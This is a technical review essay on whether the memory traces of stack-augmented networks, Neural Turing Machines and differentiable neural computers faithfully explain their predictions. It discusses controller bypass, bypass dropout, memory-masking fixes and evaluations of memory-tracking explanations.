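Those actions explain most of the counting but not why the network stops after twelve b's, because the second stack still holds everything the network pushed during the a's. Explaining the stop requires looking at the stored values as well as the pushes and pops. Near the start of the b's, the network pushes the distinctive value 0.56, and when that value returns to the top, the network predicts an a.

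### The same stack with two controllers

In Hao and colleagues' experiments, the feedforward controller is a single linear layer that computes the output and the stack instructions from the current input and the last vector read from the stack. The recurrent controller is an LSTM whose two state vectors have ten numbers each. Hao and colleagues trained ten networks on 800 strings for each combination of task and architecture, then tested each network on 1,000 strings at least about twice as long.

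In string reversal, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s, ten symbols long on average, and must output it backward. The obvious solution is to push every symbol and then pop them all. In cumulative XOR, the network must output at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the parenthesis task, it reads nested round and square brackets and must predict which kind closes next. The other two tasks are evaluating Boolean formulas and choosing between "has" and "have" in artificial English sentences. The table gives the median test accuracy in percent, with the worst and best of the ten runs in brackets.

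| Task | Linear with stack | LSTM with stack | LSTM without stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 100.0 (49.3–100.0) | 71.0 (67.2–73.7) | 68.6 (64.8–73.3) |
| Cumulative XOR | 51.9 (50.7–51.9) | 100.0 (99.7–100.0) | not run |
| Parentheses | 80.3 (59.9–83.2) | 86.8 (85.8–88.9) | 85.8 (83.5–88.0) |
| Boolean formulas | 91.2 (87.8–96.2) | 97.7 (96.8–98.4) | 97.6 (95.3–98.4) |
| Has or have | 68.8 (51.8–85.8) | 88.8 (82.4–91.2) | 88.2 (83.7–90.6) |

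On reversal, the plots of push and pop strengths fit the accuracies well. The linear controller pushes a copy of the input and then pops it to produce the output. In a variant with four symbols, two of which the network must omit from its answer, the linear controller pushes only the symbols it will need later. A reader could tell from this plot what the network does and predict that it will also work on longer strings.

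The LSTM controller pushed and popped uniformly both while reading the string and while producing the answer. In the plotted example it still correctly turned 100111 into 111001, but the pattern of pushes and pops doesn't explain how. Hao and colleagues conclude that the LSTM relied on its own recurrent state more than on the stack. The accuracies support this conclusion, since adding a stack raised the LSTM's median accuracy by only 2.4 points and the ranges with and without the stack mostly overlap.

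However, a network that pushes and pops uniformly may still be using its stack. If it pops each vector one step after pushing it, the stack can serve as an additional hidden layer. Blanking the read vector in a trained network would show how much the output depends on it, but Hao and colleagues don't report doing this.

The reversal result also has an exception, since at least one linear network did no better than guessing, scoring 49.3% on the test strings and 49.9% in training. A network with a feedforward controller can store information only in the stack, but it may not learn to use the stack during training.

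### When the stack becomes a hidden state

A single linear layer cannot compute XOR, which explains why it failed the cumulative XOR task. Hao and colleagues also tried a delayed version, in which the answer leaves out the latest symbol, giving the network two steps to do the calculation. All ten linear networks scored 100% on this version. In the plot, the vector pushed for an input of 1 alternates between two values, depending on whether the count so far is odd or even.

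The controller is feedforward, so the external memory carries all information from one step to the next, as the 2014 argument requires. Yet the memory works like a hidden state. Each pushed vector depends on the one before it, so tracing the answer back through the stack leads to every earlier input. The network is interpretable here because parity has only two values and whoever examined the network knew to look for them.

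The results on the parenthesis task are less encouraging. The linear controller used its stack, since its median accuracy without one was only 60.5%. But it only pushed and read the top of the stack, never popping, so the stack again served as unstructured memory. This time the contents did not reveal a simple rule, and the networks fell well short of solving the task. The LSTM networks had perfect accuracy in training but lost more than ten points on the longer test strings, with or without a stack, which suggests that they had not learned a stack-based method either.

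With the feedforward controller, the stack held all the information carried across time on every task, but the pushes and pops formed a recognizable algorithm only on reversal. The feedforward controller was also less accurate than the LSTM on four of the five tasks in the table. Some of that gap may not be due to recurrence, because the LSTM has nonlinear gates as well as a hidden state, and the experiment removes both. The standard solution for the parenthesis task also needs a little state outside the stack, which a linear controller does not have. A feedforward controller with a nonlinear layer would have made a fairer comparison.

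### Why training favors the hidden state

Hao and colleagues blame the way networks learn, because a network needs luck to find a real stack algorithm. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the error right away. A network can improve gradually by storing more in its unstructured memory, but a partly learned stack algorithm helps little, because popping is useful only if the right items are already on the stack in the right order. Few training examples require the full algorithm, either. In the parenthesis data, 43.8% of opening brackets close immediately, and a network can reach 71.9% accuracy with a rule that ignores nesting.

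Grefenstette and colleagues had already found a more specific cause in the gradients. The stack passes a gradient back to a push only through later reads that contain the pushed vector. If the controller starts out popping more strongly than it pushes, each vector disappears after one step and no later read contains it. The push then gets a gradient only through the controller's hidden state and the pop gets none, so training does little to move the network toward proper use of the stack.

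To remedy this, they started the pop bias at −1, which puts the initial pop strength near 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the rest of its input is close to zero. On short copying tasks, this produced the intended behavior with every random seed they tried. With the same setting, an LSTM with a stack learned reversal on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols and then correctly reversed all 1,000 test sequences of 65 to 128 symbols. The best LSTM without a stack correctly reversed 4% of them. These were the best runs, selected by training performance, but the perfect score would be hard to explain if the LSTM were not using its stack.

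A recurrent controller can therefore learn a stack algorithm. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) also reports success on nested brackets, with a network that mixes the top of the stack into its hidden state at each step. The tasks probably matter as much as the starting bias. Grefenstette and colleagues drew their symbols from a vocabulary of 128, so a sequence of 64 symbols contains 448 bits. An average training string in Hao and colleagues' reversal task contains ten bits, and their LSTM had a ten-number hidden state and a ten-number cell state available to store them.

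### Limiting the controller's own memory

Several designers dealt with the problem by giving the controller less memory of its own. The most drastic example is the comparison model in *The Kanerva Machine* (2018), a study of memory for generating images by Wu, Wayne and colleagues. They started with the differentiable neural computer, DeepMind's 2016 successor to the Neural Turing Machine, and replaced its usual LSTM controller with a two-layer feedforward network so that the recurrent state could not act as memory. They also removed the controller's direct output, because the model had to reproduce images it had seen and could have bypassed the memory by copying input straight to output.

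The second change removes the only route around the memory that a feedforward controller leaves. With both changes, everything the network outputs comes from a memory read. Wu and colleagues made them as a precaution to keep a comparison fair, not to test how the network uses memory. Only two of the six runs with the best settings reached the model's lowest error, but this doesn't show which change, if either, was responsible.

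Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Remember, Forget, and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory*, kept a recurrent controller but gave it only five hidden units, fewer than the number of values in a single input item. Their Differentiable Working Memory model uses the same attention weighting for reading and writing, and can save a past weighting as a bookmark to return to later. They trained it on sequences of about ten items and tested it on sequences of a thousand. Its accuracy was between 90% and 100% on all eight tasks, while an LSTM with over five million parameters stayed near 50% on seven of them.

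Even with only five units, the hidden state held information that controlled whether the model's attention moved but did not appear in the attention plots. In one task, the model must remember some subsequences and ignore others, called distractors, with a marker at the start of each. Plots from different training runs show two solutions. In the first, the model writes everything to memory and later returns to a bookmark to overwrite the distractors. In the second, its attention stays in place during the distractors. To do this, the model must keep track of which kind of subsequence it is in, and Jayram and colleagues explain that only the hidden state can carry this information from step to step. They did not vary the number of units, so they did not measure how the size of the hidden state affects memory use.

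Taguchi and Tsuruoka's partially non-recurrent controller computes two vectors. One depends on the previous hidden state and controls reading from and writing to memory. The other leaves out the previous hidden state, as a feedforward controller does, and goes to the output together with the read vector. The previous hidden state can therefore influence memory access but has no direct route to the output. On a copying task, only three of ten Neural Turing Machines with an ordinary LSTM controller succeeded, while all ten with the new controller did. All the poorly trained networks with the ordinary LSTM had bypassed their memory, but the plotted network with the new controller wrote the sequence to memory and read it back. On six question-answering tasks from bAbI, the new controller reduced the average error of a differentiable neural computer from 15.0% to 3.2%.

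The reversal task shows how a network can get around this restriction. With a simple recurrent controller, the new design reduced the number of perfect runs from eight to two. In a failed run, the network wrote to several slots at each step and read from just one, without going through the sequence in reverse. Taguchi and Tsuruoka suggest that the network kept part of the sequence in its hidden state and used the memory to send that part to the output. If so, the answer passed through the external memory only at the last moment, and the trace would be misleading about where the network had stored it.

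Gulcehre and colleagues found another way for a network to appear to use its memory. Each cell of their Dynamic Neural Turing Machine has a content part, which the network rewrites for every story, and an address part, which is learned during training and then stays fixed. Some networks with a recurrent controller read the cells only for their address parts, in effect using them as an extra weight matrix. The trace would show ordinary reads, even though the values returned were unrelated to the story.

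To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that encourages the network to read cells it has written:

$$\lambda \sum_t \big(1 - \bar{w}^{\,\text{write}}_t \cdot w^{\text{read}}_t\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{w}^{\,\text{write}}_t$ is the average of all write weightings up to step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. They report that the penalty works, but after sharp writes to ten different cells, it is still 0.81 for reading one of them, against 1 for an unwritten cell. It reaches zero only if every write and every read uses the same cell, which would turn the memory into a recurrent state. The need to solve the task works against this. Penalizing the trace also makes it weaker evidence, because the penalty favors reads of written cells whether or not the answer depends on those reads.

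Gulcehre and colleagues' comparison of controllers points to the same problem. Restricting each memory operation to one cell severely reduced the feedforward controller's accuracy but did not hurt that of the recurrent controller, a GRU, perhaps because the GRU did not need the memory much. They publish a plot in which a GRU-controlled network reads the fact relevant to a question, but according to the caption, the model usually reads empty slots when it uses single-cell addressing.

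Limiting the controller's memory can change how a network uses its external memory, and in copying it made the trace match the task. Bypass dropout, a milder measure with the same purpose, weakens the controller's direct route to the output during training.

### Stacks trained on sentences

In the artificial tasks, researchers knew the right algorithm in advance. For natural language, they can instead compare a network's stack operations with the phrase structure that linguists have annotated by hand for many sentences. Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, made this comparison for networks with LSTM controllers trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

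They allowed strengths above 1, and in their main model the push strength ranged from 0 to 4 while the pop strength was always 1. A strong push therefore kept a word's vector on the stack for longer. Suppose the network pushes a vector for "eat" with strength 3, then one for "the" and one for "fish" with 0.5 each. Popping 1 before each new push leaves "eat" with strength 2 after "the" and 1.5 after "fish", so the verb's vector is still on the stack when the object is complete.

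The network learned roughly this pattern of push strengths without being given labels for word categories. Nouns clustered tightly around 0.5, while verbs usually got more than 2.5. Verbs that take an object received stronger pushes than verbs that don't, and prepositions received stronger pushes than adjectives.

To parse a sentence, Merrill and colleagues split it at the word with the strongest push, joined that word to everything on its right, and repeated this within each part. In "the cats eat fresh fish", the strongest push at "eat" would separate "the cats" from "eat fresh fish". They compared the parses with annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* using F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that are found. The network scored 31.2. Always branching to the right scored 13.1, and two versions of a model designed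 for parsing scored 26.3 and 37.4. A second stack network, with a fixed push strength and a variable pop strength, scored 16.0.

The actions match known structure to some extent, but the mistakes suggest that they contain limited information about it. The parses placed prepositional phrases too high in the tree, which Merrill and colleagues think may be because prepositions get about the same push strength wherever they occur. Perhaps the strengths mostly record what kind of word the network has just read. They do not report a simple control for this, which would be to give every word its average push strength and parse the sentences again. If the score stayed near 31, the trace would contain much information about vocabulary and little about the particular sentence.

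It is also unclear how much the network relied on the stack. The LSTM computes the push strengths from its own state, so they could reflect grammar that the hidden state already represents. The stack didn't improve perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which was 92.81 with the stack and 91.69 for a plain LSTM. It did help in a separate task, predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, the best stack network was right 85.56% of the time and the LSTM 78.61%. But that network had a variable pop strength, unlike the readable language model, so the evidence that a stack is useful comes from a different network than the evidence that it is readable. With the pop strength fixed at 1, as in the language model, the stack network did slightly worse than the LSTM on most of the difficult sentences.

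Later work gives better evidence that stacks affect how a network handles sentence structure. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the rule of moving the main auxiliary verb to the front and the rule of moving the first auxiliary. They tested the networks on sentences such as "my raven that doesn't sleep does change", where only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. One stack network produced the entire correct question 32% of the time on average, compared with typically 0% in earlier work. The best results across several tasks came from transformers with a nondeterministic stack, which follows all possible sequences of actions at once and weights them. These results are about the networks' outputs, and a nondeterministic stack has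 no single sequence of pushes and pops from which to read a parse.

Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025) tested whether the stack actions need to be meaningful. In *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, one network sees a meaning and sends a short message, and a second network with an LSTM and a stack must recover the meaning. The second network learned its push, pop and read strengths in some versions, while in others the researchers drew them at random, redrawing them every time, even for the same message. The random version tended to communicate more accurately than the learned one when the meanings were simple lists of attributes, but it tended to do worse than the others when the meanings were nested brackets of several types.

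A network can therefore do well with a stack whose pushes and pops mean nothing, as long as the task doesn't depend on nesting. Kato and colleagues do not score the learned actions against correct parses, because the networks invented the messages themselves and no reference parses exist.

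## The differentiable neural computer: when the controller ignores its memory

A stack's log contains only pushes and pops. The differentiable neural computer (DNC), which DeepMind published in 2016 as the successor to the Neural Turing Machine, has more operations, and most are named for their purpose. Its log can record that the network claimed an unused slot, released an old one or followed the order of its earlier writes. This should make the log easier to interpret, if the operations do what their names suggest and the network's answers depend on them.

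### Allocation, write order and named gates

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists three weaknesses of the Neural Turing Machine. Nothing stops it from writing one sequence over another, it cannot free slots for reuse, and it loses the order of its writes when the write head jumps elsewhere.

The DNC deals with overwriting and reuse by keeping a usage number between 0 and 1 for every slot. Writing to a slot raises its usage. After a read, a *free gate* can lower it:

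$$u_t = \left(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1} \circ w^w_{t-1}\right) \circ \psi_t, \qquad \psi_t = \prod_i \left(1 - f^i_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $w^w$ is the write weighting, $w^{r,i}$ is the read weighting of head $i$, and $f^i$ is that head's free gate. If one head read a slot with full weight and that head's free gate is 0.9, the slot keeps a tenth of its usage.

To find room for something new, the DNC sorts the slots from least to most used. Each slot's share of the write is its unused fraction multiplied by the usages of all the slots before it in the list. With usages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in slots 1 to 3, slot 2 gets 0.8, slot 3 gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and slot 1 gets 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. An *allocation gate* $g^a$ blends these shares, $a_t$, with an ordinary content match, $c^w_t$, and a *write gate* $g^w$ sets the overall strength:

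$$w^w_t = g^w_t \left[g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t\right]$$

A table called the temporal link matrix records the order of writes. Its entry for slots $i$ and $j$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to $i$ straight after $j$. Multiplying a weighting by this matrix moves the focus one write forward, and multiplying by its transpose moves it one write back. Every read head has a *read mode*, three numbers that sum to 1 and set how much of the read comes from the backward step $b$, the content match $c$ and the forward step $f$:

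$$w^r_t = \pi_t[1]\, b_t + \pi_t[2]\, c_t + \pi_t[3]\, f_t$$

The read mode therefore records how a head reached a slot, which a plot of a Neural Turing Machine's weightings leaves open.

In two of the 2016 experiments, the operations clearly worked as their names suggest. In one, a DNC with only ten memory slots copied ten sequences in turn, a total of 50 vectors. The free gate was active while the network read and the allocation gate while it wrote, so it kept reusing the same slots. The other experiment required copying up to 100 vectors, which networks without the link matrix could not easily do. Both experiments used feedforward controllers. Graves and colleagues explain that they did this in the longer task to ensure that the controller could not store the sequence itself. The main experiments lack this guarantee because they used LSTM controllers.

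### What the slots contained

In the traversal task, the network receives a graph as a list of triples, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central), in random order. It then gets a starting station and a series of lines, and must output each connection along the route. Graves and colleagues trained DNCs on random graphs and tested them on an 84-connection part of the London Underground map. The DNCs averaged 98.8% accuracy on seven-step routes.

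The published trace follows a route from Victoria to Tottenham Court Road. The network wrote each triple to a separate slot. During the answer, one read head followed the links forward to retrieve the instructions in order, while the other used content lookup to find the connections. To identify what the slots held, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 40,000 written vectors to recover the triple the network received as it wrote each vector. They then applied the classifier to the last lookup key, which decoded as a triple without a destination. The key retrieved a slot that held the complete triple.

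The paper does not give the classifier's accuracy, and decoding the written vectors is weak evidence without the same test on an untrained network. The decoded key is more informative. The classifier was trained only on written vectors but could also decode the key, so the network must use a similar code to store a connection and to look one up.

The network also seems to have relied on these slots. Graves and colleagues took a DNC trained with 256 slots and varied the size of its memory and the number of triples in the graph. The number of slots it needed corresponded closely to the number of triples. We would expect this if every triple needs its own slot, but it would be hard to explain if the LSTM controller were storing the map.

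The other task was a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. The network received several goals, each a letter with a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received one of the letters and had to move the blocks to satisfy that goal. In the published example, the letter was T, and the read heads focused on the slots where the network had written goal T.

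Graves and colleagues also looked for a plan in those slots. For each of 800 episodes, they took the slots that the heads read when the letter arrived and averaged their contents as they were just after writing. Logistic regression on these averages predicted the network's first move with 89% accuracy, up to about 60 steps before the network made it, compared with 17% for guessing from the frequency of each move. They concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it.

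I would be less sure, because 17% is a low bar.

The slots contain the goal, which narrows down the first moves that make sense. A fairer baseline would be the same classifier given the raw constraints and the starting board, since only accuracy beyond that would point to a stored decision. The LSTM controller could also have held its own copy of any plan, in which case the slots would predict the move without causing it.

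In their blog post *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) say they could analyze memory use by visualizing which locations the controller read to produce which answers. This assumes that the answers came from those reads.

### A route around the memory

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, write the DNC's output as a sum:

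$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

The vector $h_t$ is the controller's output, $\mu_t$ contains the read vectors, and the matrices $W_h$ and $W_\mu$ are learned. The term $W_h h_t$ lets an LSTM controller bypass the memory and send anything it has kept in its hidden state to the network's output.

Suppose a network must choose between "kitchen" and "garden". The controller term gives them scores of 4 and 1, and the memory term adds 0.5 and 0.3, so the network answers "kitchen". Its read head may well have been on the sentence about the kitchen, which makes the trace look like an explanation, but the controller would have given the same answer without the memory term. The DNC in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) still has a separate controller vector that feeds the output.

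Franke and colleagues trained DNCs on bAbI, the short stories with questions, using identical settings but different random starting weights. Some runs learned the tasks, while others only fitted their training examples. The 2016 results were similarly uneven, with an error of 3.8% for the best of 20 runs and 16.7% on average.

Franke and colleagues computed answers from the memory term alone and compared them with the full network's answers. Runs that used the memory heavily tended to perform well, and in runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. The researchers call the correlation between memory use and performance strong but give no figure for it.

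They suspect the bypass causes this. It gives the controller a direct training signal from the start, when the memory's output is still mostly noise, so the network may learn to ignore the memory before the memory becomes useful. The LSTM controllers that ignored their stacks on the reversal task are consistent with this explanation.

*Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) argues that a controller need not write to external memory at every step, since its hidden state can hold recent inputs, and proposes writing less often to save time. During a gap in the trace of its writes, such a network may still be storing information in its hidden state.

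### Gates that mean little

The named gates were also less informative on bAbI than on copying. Franke and colleagues found that a DNC read only by content matching when it answered a question, and that the temporal links had little effect. They wrote that its use of the free, allocation and write gates did "not seem very meaningful".

They tested the finding about links by removing the link mechanism, which records the order of writes. The average error without it was 17.6%, close to the 16.7% that the 2016 paper reported with it. Taguchi and Tsuruoka had suggested that this record helps a DNC answer bAbI's questions about time, but Franke and colleagues' improved network, which doesn't keep one, got only 0.2% of those questions wrong.

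Results on copying suggest that a gate is worth interpreting when the task depends on the operation it controls. *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2021) reports that networks that generalized well mostly wrote to newly allocated slots while receiving the sequence and mostly read in sequence while reproducing it. Their write modes were often mixed during reproduction, as were their read modes during input. This makes sense because copying does not depend on what the network reads during input or writes during output, so training does little to make those operations orderly.

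### What bypass dropout changes

To make networks use their memory sooner, Franke and colleagues introduced bypass dropout. During training, it randomly sets some of the controller's activations to zero on their way to the output:

$$y_t = W_h (h_t \circ r_t) + W_\mu \mu_t$$

Each entry of $r_t$ is randomly 0 or 1. The dropout rate was 10%, so most of the signal still gets through during training, and afterwards the bypass is fully open again. The dropout doesn't affect the controller's instructions to the memory.

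The table gives the average bAbI error in percent and the standard deviation across runs. The 2016 figures come from 20 runs and the others from five.

| Version | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DNC from 2016 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Without links | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Without links, with normalization | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Without links, with bypass dropout | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Without links, with both | 6.3 | 2.7 |

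Normalization rescales the network's internal signals to keep them in a steady range. Bypass dropout alone cut the error by almost half, which supports the idea that the bypass was limiting the networks' performance.

The effect of bypass dropout on the variation between runs is less clear. The full version varies much less than the 2016 DNC, which Franke and colleagues credit to their training changes. But removing the links had already reduced the standard deviation to 1.6, and adding bypass dropout raised it to 2.9. With five runs per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. On a single bAbI task, however, they found that adding bypass dropout to normalization made convergence more reliable.

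The gates became easier to interpret too. Plots for one story from the simplest task show that the improved network allocated a fresh slot for new information and used content matching to add to an existing entry. The write gate blocked words such as articles and prepositions, and the memory's influence peaked when the network had to answer. This is only one story, but it suggests that the gates become meaningful when the network depends on the memory.

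The version with the lowest error is harder to trace. It adds a second LSTM that reads the story backward and helps decide what to write, which reduced the error to 3.2%. A write made at the first sentence can therefore reflect the question at the end. The trace still gives the correct time of each write, but it no longer shows that the written information had appeared in the input by then.

### Freeing a slot does not empty it

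Even when a network relies on its memory, an operation's name can mislead. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) point out that de-allocation lowers a slot's usage number but doesn't erase its contents. Content lookup doesn't depend on usage, so it can still find those contents until a later write erases them.

This causes trouble when a network must copy several sequences in turn. It can tag the first slot of each sequence and search for the tag to find where to start copying. After copying the first sequence, it frees the slots it has read. When it searches for the start of the second, the old tag still matches as well as the new one, so the read returns a blend of the two slots. Someone studying the log would see an open free gate and usage near zero, and might reasonably conclude that the first sequence was gone.

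Csordás and Schmidhuber fixed this by multiplying the slot's contents by $\psi_t$, the same factor that lowers its usage. Free gates tend to be almost fully open, so the multiplication leaves the contents close to zero. Content lookup uses cosine similarity, which normally depends only on a vector's direction, but for vectors this small, a constant added to the formula for numerical stability dominates the result and hides the slot from lookup. The original DNC failed on a version of the task with up to 14 sequences, but it solved that version perfectly with this fix and a way to sharpen the temporal links.

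Content lookup has a similar problem, because the similarity score depends on everything in a slot, including the data being retrieved. Suppose the first number in a slot is a tag, and the key is 1 for the tag and 0 elsewhere. A slot with a tag of 1 and three other 1s scores 0.5, but a slot with the same tag and eight other 1s scores only 0.33. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask parts of the key and slots so that they don't affect the score. Together, masking and proper de-allocation reduced their average bAbI error from 16.9% to 9.5%.

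The read mode can also be misleading. Temporal links blur with repeated use. If each step forward keeps 90% of the weight on the right slot, only 43% remains there after eight steps. Without sharpening, the network hardly used the links when copying and relied on content lookup. Csordás and Schmidhuber think it probably learned a counter and used the count as the lookup key. If so, the read mode would indicate a search by content while the network was stepping through a list.

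They also guessed that the original DNC copes with shorter versions of the task by using a different key for each sequence, but they could not confirm this because "neither the write vector nor the look-up key is easily human-interpretable". They had the complete trace and knew where everything was, but could not tell what it meant.

### Measuring the memory's influence

A tidy memory trace can exist beside a computation that doesn't use it. Any explanation that cites particular reads therefore needs evidence that the memory affects the answers, and researchers should collect that evidence before interpreting the trace. Franke and colleagues' measurement compares two outputs from the same trained network on the same questions:

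$$y^{\text{full}}_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b, \qquad y^{\text{memory}}_t = W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

If accuracy stays high with the memory term alone, the reads contain enough information to answer. If accuracy falls sharply, the full network's answers depend on the controller term. Running the controller term alone as well would show whether both terms contain the answer, in which case neither would be necessary.

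A similar test exposed the same failure in language models. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, studied models converted to a design that needs less compute and combines two branches by adding them. One branch uses each of the last 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other uses a fixed-size summary of everything earlier. Mistral-7B, one of the models, averaged 65.48 on six benchmarks with both branches and 65.56 with the recent tokens alone. With the summary alone it averaged 34.78, barely above the 34.40 it averaged with neither branch. A test of a DNC's memory needs the same kind of baseline, since a model can answer some questions correctly by guessing.

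Their remedy also resembles bypass dropout. During training, they randomly switched off the dominant branch, starting at 90% of the time in one version. Models trained this way did much better with both branches than with the recent tokens alone.

For a DNC, the comparison can underestimate the memory's influence. The controller receives each read vector at the next step, so a network could read a fact from memory and answer one step later through the controller term. The comparison can also overestimate how much the memory stores. A controller might keep the information in its hidden state and send it through the memory just before answering, as in Taguchi and Tsuruoka's failed reversal runs. Changing a slot's contents well before the answer, without changing the controller's state, would help detect both cases.

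A network's memory can also have high influence without the network reasoning as intended. One bAbI task asks for an animal's color. For example, if Lily and Bernhard are frogs and Bernhard is yellow, the expected answer for Lily is yellow. Franke and colleagues noticed that a network could get about half of the training questions right by choosing the color mentioned most often, and their networks stayed at an error of about 52%. When they added training stories in which no color or animal was repeated, the error of the backward-reading version fell to zero. A network that counts colors could keep its tally in the external memory and pass the influence test without connecting Lily to Bernhard.

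## Explaining predictions from a log of reads and writes

If a network uses its memory, its log of reads and writes should help us find the parts of the input that led to a particular answer. In *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) used this idea to rank the inputs behind each prediction, and they evaluated the rankings. They used a simplified DNC with an LSTM controller.

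### From a log to a ranking

Their main test was the Story Cloze Test, in which a network reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Memory tracking has four steps:

1. As the network reads the story, log the slots it writes at each word. A slot counts as written if its write weight is above the average for that step, which usually leaves one slot or a few.
2. As the network reads the ending that it goes on to choose, log the slots with the highest read weights at each step. The main experiment used the top ten.
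3. Use the first log to trace each of those slots back to a word in the story.
4. Count the reads for each sentence and rank the sentences.

If $W_s$ is the set of slots written at word $s$, and $R^i_t$ is the set that head $i$ read most at step $t$ of the ending, the score of a sentence $P$ is

$$a(P) = \sum_{t} \sum_{i} \sum_{s \in P} \left| W_s \cap R^i_t \right|$$

La Rosa (2020) gives an example in a blog post about the paper. A story has four sentences with three, two, one and two words, and each word has its own slot, numbered 1 to 8. While reading the ending, the network mostly reads slots 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7. This makes three reads from the first sentence, two from the second, none from the third and one from the fourth.

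The score ignores how strong each read was, so a slot with a weight of 0.8 counts the same as one with 0.01 if both are in the top ten. It also favors long sentences. In the example, the first sentence has three of the eight words, so a network that read slots at random would still give it three eighths of its reads.

A plain LSTM's predictions can't be explained this simply. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, explain that an LSTM merges each step into its cell and then discards the separate hidden state, so there is no later read to trace back. Saving all the hidden states and finding the ones most similar to the state at prediction time would not show that those states influenced the answer, because the LSTM itself never looks them up.

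### What they changed in the network

An ordinary DNC's log would be harder to interpret because its write head can return to a slot with similar contents. Several facts about one character might then end up in the same slot, and a later read could not be traced to just one of them. La Rosa and colleagues disabled content matching for writes, so their network always looks for unused slots. They gave it 512 slots, far more than the number of words in a four-sentence story.

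They also stopped feeding read vectors back to the controller. With that feedback, whatever the network had just read would influence what it wrote next, and each slot would hold traces of other slots. They removed the record of write order too, but only because it slowed training and made the network less accurate. They added bypass dropout at a rate of 20% to push the network to use its memory.

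The log is therefore clean partly because of these restrictions. La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), even describes memory-augmented networks as more opaque than the same networks without a memory, and presents memory tracking as a way to compensate. The restrictions did not visibly reduce accuracy on Story Cloze, where the simplified DNC chose the right ending 72.1% of the time, the same as the comparison LSTM system. But a memory that avoids overwriting has to grow with the input.

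*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory component for language models and similarly labels each slot with the tokens from its latest write. In one example, a model had to recall a six-digit passkey hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, and most of the top eight slots at each step contained the right next token. These labels are most reliable when a new write fully replaces the slot's old contents. La Rosa and colleagues avoided the problem of leftover contents by giving each word a fresh slot.

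### A test with a known answer

La Rosa and colleagues tested the method on a maze where they knew which input mattered before applying it to stories. An agent walks down a corridor of 25 steps and must turn north or south at the end. Each step shows a symbol for north or south, but only the symbol at one step is reliable, and a number shown at the start identifies that step. The agent gets a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.

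The researchers checked whether the relevant step was in one of the two slots that the agent read most at the junction. They allowed two because the agent might also need to read the starting number. In each of ten training runs, the relevant step was in one of those two slots at least 60% of the time. Picking two of about 25 slots at random would find it about 8% of the time, so the log carries information about the decision. As the agent's rewards rose during training, the relevant step also appeared in the two most-read slots more often.

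The agents learned to solve the maze consistently, even though the log sometimes pointed to the wrong step. When the agent still turned the right way in those cases, information about the symbol probably reached the output by another route. The agent needs to remember only one bit, which an LSTM can easily hold in its hidden state from the relevant step until the junction. The LSTM could send the bit straight to the output or write it to every later memory slot. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes ignores the memory and uses the LSTM's output instead.

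### How much one sentence explains

No sentence in a story is known to be the relevant one, so La Rosa and colleagues instead replaced the full story with a single sentence and checked whether the network still chose the same ending. They did this with the best-ranked sentence, the worst-ranked one and a random one, and called the rate of agreement "explanation accuracy".

On the test stories, agreement was 63.8% for the best sentence, 55.6% for a random one and 53.6% for the worst. The thesis gives the same results, rounded to 0.64, 0.56 and 0.54, under the name "fidelity".

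The effect is real but small. Guessing between the two endings would match the network's prediction about 50% of the time. The best sentence alone reproduced the prediction for 63.8% of the 1,871 test stories, 8.2 points more than a random sentence did. That difference is about 150 stories, which is too many to be sampling noise. But La Rosa and colleagues conclude that their explanations are sufficient to reproduce the network's inference, which is much too strong when the best sentence failed to do so for more than a third of the stories.

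A random sentence is also an easy baseline to beat. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018), a network given only the fourth and last sentence of each story got 76.5% of the endings right, compared with 71.6% for a version given the full story. Always choosing the fourth sentence might therefore do as well as memory tracking, and so might choosing the longest, but La Rosa and colleagues report neither comparison.

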